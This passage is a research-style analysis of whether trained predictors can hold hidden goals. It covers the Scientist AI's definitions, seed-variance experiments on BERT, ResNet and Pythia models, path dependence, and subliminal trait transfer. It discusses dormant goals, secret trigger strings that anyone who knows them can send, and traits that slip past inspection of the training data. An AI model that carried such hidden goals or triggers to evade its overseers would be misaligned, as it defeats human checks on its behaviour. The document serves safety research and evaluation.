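The 2026 paper on the Scientist AI takes the behavioural side, since its accuracy conditions concern only answers. One of these conditions, epistemic caution, limits unwarranted confidence. For a tolerance of 0.1, a predictor fails on a query if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. The share of such failures among queries in actual use must shrink to zero as training continues.

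A guardrail that answers 0.01 when the posterior is 0.5 fails this test on that query. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that unstated deductions in the inner layers do not violate the test. A goal that changes no answer passes for the same reason.

They also define a predictor's answers as showing no preference about the future if the answers stay the same under any relabelling of future outcomes that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance of moving up, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the number towards 10 by publishing 0.75 whenever it is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

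Swapping up and down makes no difference to the prior in this example, so a predictor without a preference must give "up" at 5 the same probability as "down" at −5. The steering predictor fails because it gives "up" 0.75 at 5 and "down" 0.25 at −5. A predictor that steers towards 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the definition is not a practical test to run on a trained network from the outside. A silent goal automatically satisfies the definition because it changes no answer.

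They accept that some internal representations might hold beliefs that no sentence in the system's language can express, but their formal definition of a dangerous predictor depends only on the effects of released answers. They argue that a dangerous inner optimizer must show up in explanations or in answers about harm. This argument is sound for a predictor whose weights never change and whose only outputs are answers and explanations, because such a predictor has no other way to affect the world.

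It would not be sound for a network that someone trains further. Bengio and colleagues say, for example, that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would fall outside the setting they analyse and bring back the selection pressure they want to remove. They leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to later work.

### A rule for frozen and reused predictors

One workable criterion is that a goal counts as hidden if it would change the system's behavior in some use that its operators plan or cannot prevent. Under this criterion, the two views differ on fewer practical questions than their definitions suggest.

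| Goal | Behavioural view | Structural view | Frozen predictor | Reused weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | No goal | Depends on its role inside | Does not count | Treat as possibly dormant |
| Off-training | Goal | Goal | Counts | Counts |
| Unfindable | Goal, but tests miss it | Goal, perhaps visible in the weights | Counts if the query can arrive in use | Counts if the query can arrive in use |
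| Dormant | No goal until reuse | Depends on its role inside | Does not count while frozen | Counts |

For a frozen predictor, deciding whether a goal counts as hidden means looking only at answers, including answers to queries that training never sampled. A goal that changes none of these answers is no objection to the claim about the Scientist AI in this setting, because safety doesn't require ruling it out. A goal that can't be found matters if the query that triggers it can reach the system. If the trigger is a string of 128 random bits, it will practically never occur by chance, but anyone who knows the string can send it. If the trigger is the factors of a published number, someone could send it without malice.

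If an agent uses the frozen predictor and sees only its answers, silent goals still don't matter. Off-training goals matter more, because the agent may send many queries unlike those in training. Silent goals also matter if the agent reads the predictor's inner layers, or if its developers train the two together by adjusting the predictor's weights. Bengio's suggestion of training an agent together with its guardrail would need checking on this point.

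Retraining raises the same question. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added to the dataset for a new training run. A run that starts from fresh random weights discards any silent goal in the old network, but one that continues from the old weights may keep it. They also say that the predictor should not start from a pre-trained language model, yet they suggest experiments that do, and these would inherit whatever the language model's weights contain. Operators can promise to keep a predictor frozen, but if its weights are published or stolen, whoever holds them can fine-tune them.

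## Measuring how differently equally good networks behave

Researchers measure how much trained networks differ by training the same design several times and comparing the results. They can't infer these differences from the fact that the near-optimal set can contain networks that give almost any answer to some queries that training never sampled.

### How to make the comparison

D'Amour and colleagues train the same network design repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, using a new seed each time. They confirm that the runs score almost equally on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, so all of them belong to the near-optimal set. Then they apply a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to show how a predictor behaves in a situation that matters in use. If the runs get very different results, the training procedure is underspecified in that respect.

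A stress test might score one subgroup of patients separately, use pictures from a camera that took none of the training pictures, or change an input in a way that shouldn't change the correct answer. The test must not be used to choose the settings or discard runs, because the remaining runs will then agree on it more than unselected runs from the same training procedure would.

The test also has to cover something the training data don't determine. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 per day. The two forecasts fit the first weeks equally well,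 and a test on other early days wouldn't distinguish them. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 23% in the first forecast and about 40% in the second.

The last step is to compare the spread with sampling noise. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and every run gets the same 700 right and the same 100 wrong. On the other 200, each answer has an even chance of being right, independently of the others. The runs are equally good and score 80% on average, but their scores have a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of about 0.7 percentage points, and the best and worst of ten runs will typically be about two points apart.

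Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derives a formula that removes this noise. Let V be the variance of the test score across runs. For each of the n questions, let vᵢ be the variance across runs of being right or wrong on question i. If half the runs get a question right, for instance, vᵢ is 0.25. The estimated variance of the runs' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of such questions, is

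n/(n − 1) × (V − (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n²).

In the example, the sum of the vᵢ is 200 × 0.25 = 50, and dividing by 1,000² gives 0.00005. V has the same value, so the estimate is zero.

Runs can give different answers even when the estimate is zero. In the example, any two runs usually score within a point of each other, but on about 100 of the 1,000 questions one is right and the other is wrong. Each run gets about half of those 100 right, so the scores stay close. A hidden goal would affect particular answers, so anyone looking for one should record how often the runs disagree as well as how they score.

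### How the comparison can mislead

The most common weakness is using too few training runs, because training is expensive. If one run in twenty behaves unusually, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimates of spread from a handful of runs are also imprecise. With five runs and normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

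Equally good networks will differ little on tests that closely resemble the training data, however they behave elsewhere, as with the query (1, 0.9) in the two-weight example.

Another mistake is to treat runs as equally good when some are better. D'Amour and colleagues therefore check whether a run's rank on the ordinary test predicts its rank on the stress test. If it does, the runs were not close enough in quality.

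Varying the seed also explores only some of the near-optimal networks, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative. A wide spread in behaviour across seeds shows that the training procedure doesn't fully determine how a network behaves. A narrow spread shows only that these seeds led to similar networks, and other equally good networks may still behave differently.

### The founding experiments

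McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, applied this kind of comparison to BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and in the order of the training examples. On new examples similar to the training data, every copy's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

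The stress test consists of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it, so a network can score well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors on 1,000 pairs would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 points.

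On the other five of the test's six main categories, the copies' results were fairly consistent. Sometimes the copies were consistently wrong. For example, "the nurse was thanked by the pilot" doesn't imply that the nurse thanked the pilot, but no copy got more than 4% of such pairs right. So agreement between copies is not evidence that their shared answer is correct.

D'Amour and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on systems closer to commercial use. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The test set has 50,000 pictures, so sampling noise could account for a standard deviation of at most about 0.2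 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Changing the brightness instead gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so the spread depends on the kind of corruption.

The problem persisted in a stronger network. D'Amour and colleagues took a larger classifier, pre-trained on about 300 million pictures, and fine-tuned it 30 times. The standard deviation of accuracy across these 30 copies was only 0.8 points on pixelated pictures, but it was 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. Two copies gave different labels to 6% of ordinary pictures and 25% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. For ResNet-50, the figures were 16% and 51%.

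The medical results vary in strength. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Using 287 pictures from the new camera, D'Amour and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.007 that so large a difference would arise by chance. They also compared two copies in detail and found that the relation between predicted and actual disease rates was nearly the same in both for the four familiar cameras, but clearly different for the new one.

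The evidence from a system for classifying skin conditions is weaker. There were four tests, one per skin type, of whether accuracy varied more across ten copies of the system than noise would explain. Only one test gave a notable result (p = 0.03), and four such tests will produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time by chance.

Another experiment used hospital records from about 700,000 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The timing of a blood test partly reflects hospital routine rather than the patient's health, so D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Across 15 networks (five seeds for each of three designs), performance fell and became more varied. Two networks that differed only in seed also changed their decisions at mostly different points in patients' records,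 so doctors relying on different networks would have received different warnings.

For text, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy at deciding whom a pronoun refers to ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then measured how strongly each network linked occupations to "she" rather than "he", and correlated this with the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different kinds of model, so changing the seed produced about as much variation as changing the kind of model. Accuracy on the pronoun task barely predicted the correlation.

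Of these early results, the tendency to associate jobs with one sex comes closest to a hidden goal, because it is systematic and does not show up in the score. But it is not a preference over outcomes, and finding such preferences requires different tests.

### Equal loss and different inner layers

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied networks that give nearly the same answers but have different inner layers. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for one dataset. A network trained normally reached 3.204, and another of the same design, trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks, reached 3.206. They then fitted a simple classifier to the numbers inside each network and used it for new tasks.

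| Predictor | Training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained network | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network with the harmful extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss but was the least useful for both tasks. Larger networks also did up to 6.9 points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Networks often kept improving on the new tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

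These differences appear only when someone reuses a network's inner layers, which is also when a dormant goal could matter. They aren't evidence that two networks with frozen weights would answer any query differently. The experiment also didn't compare networks trained from different random seeds. Training with the harmful extra objective shows that an unusual network can have nearly the lowest loss, but not that ordinary training would ever produce one.

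### Language models trained from different seeds

Most early text experiments fine-tuned a shared model, which could hide differences that arise in pre-training. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared models pre-trained separately. They assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens (words or pieces of words). The seed controlled both the starting weights and how the training procedure arranged the text.

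Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly stable across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models. Their loss rose suddenly during training and their final scores were clearly worse, so they do not count as equally good. A researcher who had trained only five of those ten models would have had a 22% chance of seeing neither failure.

Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If each question had four equally popular options, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models with about the same score chose different answers on 37.5% of questions.

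Multiple-choice answers don't show how confident a model is. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) therefore compares the probabilities that models assign to every possible next token. It uses five random seeds at each model size and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, if one model gives two words probabilities of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.51 nats.

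They found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probabilities to every token, and their divergence barely changes.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the models learn how common each token is and quickly become more alike.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use context and quickly become less alike.
- After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest end about as far apart as they began.

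During the third phase, the models' loss keeps falling even as their predictions diverge. This can happen when the models improve in different contexts. Suppose a word has a true probability of 0.9 in each of two contexts, and two models start by giving it 0.5 in both. One model then learns the correct probability in the first context, and the other learns it in the second. Each model's average loss above the optimum falls from 0.37 to 0.18 nats, while the average divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44 nats.

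The later agreement is also uneven. Models agree most on common tokens and function words such as "the", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they end further apart than they started. Fehlauer and colleagues used fewer than 5,000 tokens of test text, and one of the two failed runs was among their five largest models. That run probably increased the measured divergence at the largest size, so it is unlikely to explain why larger models became more alike.

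*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) contains evidence that two runs can have almost the same loss without giving almost the same answers, even on text like the training text. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-weight model five times on 200 million tokens, with a different seed each time, and the final losses had a standard deviation of only 0.008 nats. They also combined models from different seeds into an ensemble, which averages the logarithms of the models' probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

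The benefit of such an ensemble measures how much its members disagree. If Z is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, then

ensemble loss = average loss of the members + average of ln Z.

Z equals 1 if the members agree exactly and is smaller otherwise, so the loss falls only if they disagree. For example, averaging a predicted probability of 0.9 with one of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.11 nats. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve gives a single model a loss of about 3.6, and an ensemble of three scored below 3.43. This gain of at least 0.15 nats is nearly twenty times the standard deviation of the final losses. Their models were trained many times over on the same small body of text, so models trained on more data might disagree less.

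### Certified robustness

Networks can also agree on an input but differ on slightly changed versions of it. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, stopping each once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They used a program that tries to prove that no change to a picture within a given limit would alter the network's answer. With a limit of 0.007 on each pixel, it succeeded on an average of 54.3% of pictures. The standard deviation across networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 for accuracy.

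Le and Cao tested only 100 pictures per network, but noise could account for at most 5 points of that spread. Networks that did well on one half of the pictures also did well on the other half. Their second experiment, on pictures of frost on Mars, is less convincing. At five of the six limits they tried, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, only a little above what noise could produce. In both experiments, the program stopped after five minutes per picture, so a missing proof doesn't mean that a small change would alter the answer.

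### Evidence that the seed matters little

On inputs like the training data, differences in overall quality between seeds can be very small. Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR10. Test accuracy differed by 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst runs, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If every run were equally good, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, so removing it leaves √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points. Jordan also split the test pictures in half and found that the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so choosing the seed with the best test score would improve accuracy on new pictures very little.

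This result holds only after full training. With 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. The result also has exceptions. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each on one task and estimated a true standard deviation of 2.08 points for the large version and 0.21 for the smaller one. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version, so general instability in fine-tuning probably doesn't explain their results.

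For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that average accuracy varied between seeds by 0.034 points on ordinary test pictures and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The variation was larger on the unfamiliar pictures, but still small.

Loss is also a useful guide to average scores on other tasks. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, ensembles with lower loss did better on three standard sets of questions. Going from one 300-million-weight model to an ensemble of five raised average accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0%. Liu and colleagues accept that models with lower loss generally perform better later. This helps an engineer choose between models whose losses differ noticeably, but it helps little when the losses are the same, and it concerns averages over many questions rather than particular answers.

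Some internal structure also seems to recur across random seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four small language models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. For each token in its context, they estimated how changes to each of the 16 attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the text) would affect the prediction. They then mapped the tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar estimates close together. Word endings, numbers and spaces occupied similar regions in all four models, and the maps developed similarly during training.

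Van der Wal and colleagues found similar regularity in larger models. Except in the two failed runs, training went through similar stages at about the same time for every seed, so different seeds do not produce unrelated networks. But the same models disagreed on many individual questions, and such maps are too coarse to rule out differences of this kind.

### Where the differences are large

The table gives the standard deviation across runs, in percentage points, for four of these experiments. The figures for sketches exclude the noise, which was removed using Jordan's formula.

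| Stress test | Runs | Ordinary accuracy | Stress test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches instead of photographs | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Pixelated photographs | 50 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Sentences with subject and object swapped | 100 | under 0.5 | 17 |
| Proofs that digits withstand small changes | 10 | 0.06 | 28.9 |

Equally good networks differ least in their average accuracy on familiar inputs. Their individual answers differ more, even on those inputs, mainly where the networks are uncertain. They differ most where several rules fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on the test, as word overlap and grammar do in McCoy and colleagues' experiment.

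Distance from the training data is therefore not enough to predict where equally good networks will disagree. In the two-weight example, every zero-loss predictor gives the same answer to (2, 2), even though it is further from the training point than (1, 0.9), where their answers differ. The copies of BERT also agreed on passive sentences, although these exposed the same shortcut as the sentences on which the copies varied.

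Networks with a low enough loss must agree closely on the queries that training samples. If a network's logarithmic loss is ε nats above the optimum, its probabilities differ from the correct ones by at most √(ε/2) on average. Two such networks therefore differ by at most √(2ε) on average, which is 0.14 for ε = 0.01 and 0.014 for ε = 0.0001. This may partly explain why Fehlauer and colleagues' larger models became more alike. But the networks can still differ widely on a query that training almost never samples, as in the guardrail example.

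The largest language models in these comparisons have 410 million weights, far fewer than today's leading systems. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained ten models with 7 billion weights each but did not release the intermediate versions. Agreement on ordinary text may well keep improving with size. The image experiments give less reason to expect the same on stress tests, since the larger classifier varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures but more on pictures with altered contrast.

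## Finding what in the training run chose the network

Because a seed usually fixes both the starting weights and the data order, comparing seeds shows how much chance matters, but not which of the two made the difference. The optimizer, the architecture and the length of training normally stay the same across seeds, so the comparison doesn't show their effects. Researchers separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed.

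### Changing one thing at a time

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares networks trained from five sets of starting weights and with three data orders. Changing the starting weights affected accuracy on unfamiliar inputs about as much as changing the data order did, but neither change affected accuracy on inputs like the training data.

This kind of comparison can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. Suppose a network generalizes well from starting weights A with data order 1, and from B with order 2, but badly from A with 2 or B with 1. Each set of starting weights then works half the time, and so does each data order, so comparing either factor alone shows no difference. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) presents evidence of such an effect. The experiment paired the starting weights of each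 of ten pre-training seeds with the data orders of the other nine, making ninety new combinations. A seed's original score had little correlation with how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). There was only one run per combination, so some of this could be noise.

In a related test with 43 pre-training seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, the pre-training seed accounted for 73.6% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned networks generalized. That proportion won't hold everywhere, since the wide spread among McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT arose entirely in fine-tuning.

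Researchers also have to check that the factor they meant to vary did vary. Van der Wal and colleagues released some models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used models from this collection to compare the effects of starting weights and data order. It found that runs meant to differ in starting weights were highly consistent and that data order seemed to matter somewhat more. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released models had not used different seeds for their starting weights, which may explain the consistency.

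### What theory proves in simple cases

For linear models, we can calculate exactly what the starting weights contribute. With squared error, every step of gradient descent is a combination of the training inputs, so the part of the weights at right angles to all of those inputs never changes. In the two-weight example, that part is the difference w1 − w2, which stayed at 3 throughout the run that started from (3, 0).

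Weight decay, a common addition to training, changes this by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, the difference between the weights is multiplied by 0.999 at each step. It falls from 3 to about 1.1 after 1,000 steps and to 0.02 after 5,000. The sum w1 + w2 settles near its final value of 1.995 within about ten steps, so the training loss is close to its lowest value long before the effect of the starting weights has faded.

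Classification works differently, because the logarithmic loss never reaches zero. If a straight boundary separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin (the greatest distance to the nearest example). This holds for any starting weights, provided the step size is small enough. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the result matters because infinitely many boundaries fit when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, and some of those boundaries generalize badly.

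The approach is extremely slow. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from the widest-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Suppose (1, 1) is a "yes", (−1, −1) is a "no", and a positive value of w1·x1 + w2·x2 means "yes". The widest-margin direction is (1, 1), which gives "yes" for the query (1, −0.9). If one run starts from (3, 0) and another from (0, 3), both weights again change by equal amounts in each run. The difference w1 − w2 therefore stays at 3 in the first run and −3 in the second, so they never agree on the query (1, −1). When the training loss has fallen to one millionth, the first run gives (1, −0.9) a 97% chance of being a "yes" and the second gives it 10%. With a step size of 0.1, the second run would need about 3 × 10²⁵ steps before its answer became "yes".

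*Position* (2026) notes that mathematicians have extended the margin result to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The extended result still describes the limit of training, and real training stops far short of that limit.

### How the optimizer changes the result

Soudry and colleagues stress that this preference for wide margins comes from gradient descent, not from the loss. Coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, also ends at a widest margin, but with the size of the weights measured by adding their absolute values instead of their squares. Suppose the training examples are (1, 2), labeled "yes", and (−1, −2), labeled "no", and both methods start with all weights at zero. Gradient descent raises the second weight twice as fast as the first, while coordinate descent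 raises only the second. Both fit the examples perfectly, but for the query (3, −1), the weights from gradient descent give "yes" and those from coordinate descent give "no".

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that engineers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. One of their examples is close to Zhao's trick of storing each weight as a square, but it leaves the weights as they are and multiplies each weight's update by the weight's size. Small weights then hardly move, and training tends towards networks in which most weights are close to zero. In the two-weight example, this would also take the run from (3, 0) to (2, 0).

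In their other example, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on several digit-recognition tasks in turn. They started from identical weights and compared three optimizers: stochastic gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo, which accounts for how a change in one weight affects the slope for others. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their inner layers used fewer dimensions. However, Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training according to test error, so the networks' losses weren't matched. They call their examples closer to thought experiments. The examples make it plausible that different optimizers select different kinds of solution, but they don't measure how different the solutions are at equal loss.

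### When a network forgets where it started

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this on image networks trained on CIFAR10. They varied the overall size of the random starting weights by a factor of 25 and averaged over ten seeds at each size. With plain stochastic gradient descent, small steps and batches of 128 images, nine-layer networks classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly at every starting weight size, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest.

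More training did not help. Going from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left the gap almost unchanged. Other changes to the procedure did reduce it:

| Training procedure | Gap in test accuracy across starting sizes |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, small steps | 26.5 points |
| The same, with steps 100 times larger | 8.1 points |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight | 4.3 points |
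| Steps ten times larger, plus a penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| A standard, well-tuned procedure | 0.0 points |

When a penalty on large weights causes the forgetting, Das and colleagues measure time by the strength of the penalty multiplied by the sum of all the step sizes, rather than by the number of passes, which they conclude is the wrong measure. The same quantity determines how much weight decay shrinks the starting difference in the two-weight example. After 5,000 steps it equals 0.01 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 5, so the difference has shrunk to about 3 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.02.

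The zero in the last row is reassuring about average accuracy, but it concerns only the overall size of the starting weights.

### Small early changes and separate basins

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for much smaller influences. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, and changed the copy's weights slightly. They then trained both networks on exactly the same data in the same order, so any difference between them at the end must come from that change.

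To compare the two final networks, they measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. The zero-loss solutions in the two-weight example have no barrier between them, because every point on the line between them also has zero loss. A deep network can have many low-loss regions, or basins, separated by barriers.

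Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. After only 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the original random weights to produce a barrier.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, if a program stores one weight as v², then v = 1 and v = −1 give the same function, but v = 0, halfway between them, gives a different one. Kwok and colleagues therefore tried reordering the units of one network to match the other. The barriers remained, and the networks' inner layers also differed. A better matching method might still remove some barriers, but real differences in function are the more likely explanation.

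Adam and weight decay made the networks in this experiment more sensitive to small changes, although similar methods removed the effect of the starting weights' size in Das and colleagues' experiment. So a training procedure can remove the effect of one property of the starting weights and still lead nearly identical runs to different solutions. Using wider, shallower networks and raising the step size more slowly at the start made training more stable, but didn't remove the early sensitivity.

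Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, connected basins to behaviour. They took McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of BERT and compared the five that did best on sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings with the five that did worst. Barriers were generally low between two good copies and between two bad ones, but high between a good copy and a bad one, even though Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary sentences. Across all the copies, they found two clusters. Copies in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, and those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

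They then tracked networks during fine-tuning on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Some networks near the edge of the worse cluster moved towards the better one. Networks near the centre of either cluster settled further into it, so longer training would not have moved them to the other. The clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary performance, so the networks in different basins were not perfectly matched. Still, an ordinary fine-tuning run can settle on a rule early and keep it.

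### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Starting weights can also affect what a network learns from data that seem unrelated to the result. In experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model that favoured a particular animal generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out everything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student often came to favour the same animal. They called this subliminal learning. It occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their starting weights were independent.

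Their explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. The student then differs from the teacher only by the change that gave the teacher its preference, so a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to reproduce part of that change. A student that started from different weights differs from the teacher in many other ways, and can learn to match the numbers without moving closer to the teacher's animal preference.

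Tang and colleagues have since shown that a student is more likely to pick up a teacher's preference if the two start from the same weights, but that this isn't necessary. They fine-tuned small language models on numbers generated by a teacher with the preference, and compared them with control students fine-tuned on numbers from a model without it.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
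|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The measured effect is an increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. In the first family of models, sharing starting weights mattered more than sharing data order. In a second family, transfer was weaker between different models than within one model, but sharing starting weights had no clear advantage over sharing training text. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, those from the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

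Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models of about 7 billion weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, though they used a much smaller model and sometimes trained it long enough to damage its general ability.

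*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that keeps mentioning owls may have picked up the teacher's preference for owls, or only the concept of an owl. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about hidden goals. They are better evidence that reading through the training data is not a reliable safeguard, because the network may acquire a trait even if the reader finds no mention of it.

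### Path dependence and tests on a single run

Training is path-dependent when small differences during a run lead to large differences in how the final network behaves. The Alignment Forum post *path dependence in ml inductive biases* describes two extremes. When path dependence is high, early events determine the outcome, as in the basins that trapped some of Juneja and colleagues' networks. When it is low, different runs converge on one solution, and late changes can erase features specific to an early stage.

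The two-weight example can be path dependent or not, depending on the training procedure. Without weight decay, the initial weights permanently determine the answer to the input (1, −1). With enough decay, every run ends with weights near (1, 1) and answers about 0. One commenter on the post argues that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, and that developers could choose processes partly by how path dependent they are.

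The same process can also be path-dependent in one respect and not in another. The models of van der Wal and colleagues, for example, developed alike but disagreed on individual questions. The commenter adds that low path dependence is hard to prove, because one would have to show that two networks are equivalent on practically all inputs, and a single clear difference would refute it.

When path dependence is high and a developer's thorough tests find no sign of a hidden goal in one predictor, the result applies only to those weights, not to the procedure that produced them. A single clean run is weak evidence about other runs. At 95% confidence, it rules out only a rate of bad runs above 95%, whereas ten clean runs would rule out a rate above 26%. The developer would need to test again after retraining with new data, and another laboratory couldn't rely on the result for its own near-copy.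 High path dependence also makes checks and corrections early in training more useful, because what they find or change is likely to last.

If path dependence is low, one run is representative of the rest. But a flaw that the tests missed is probably in every run, so comparing seeds won't expose it. Checks made early in training are also less reliable, since later training may overturn their results.

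*How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats high and low path dependence as two separate scenarios, because researchers understand inductive biases too poorly to say which is right. It seems sensible for a developer who doesn't know which one applies to cover both in a safety claim, by testing several runs and also looking for flaws that all of them share.

### Narrowing the choice

Developers can reduce the number of solutions that training might return. In the two-weight example, they could add a second training point such as (1, −1) with its correct output, require the two weights to be equal, or use weight decay. Each would make all runs give the same output for (1, −1), but only the new point adds evidence. The other two methods make every run output about 0, although the original data don't determine the output for that input. With either of those methods, agreement between runs is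 no longer a useful sign of how much the data support an output.

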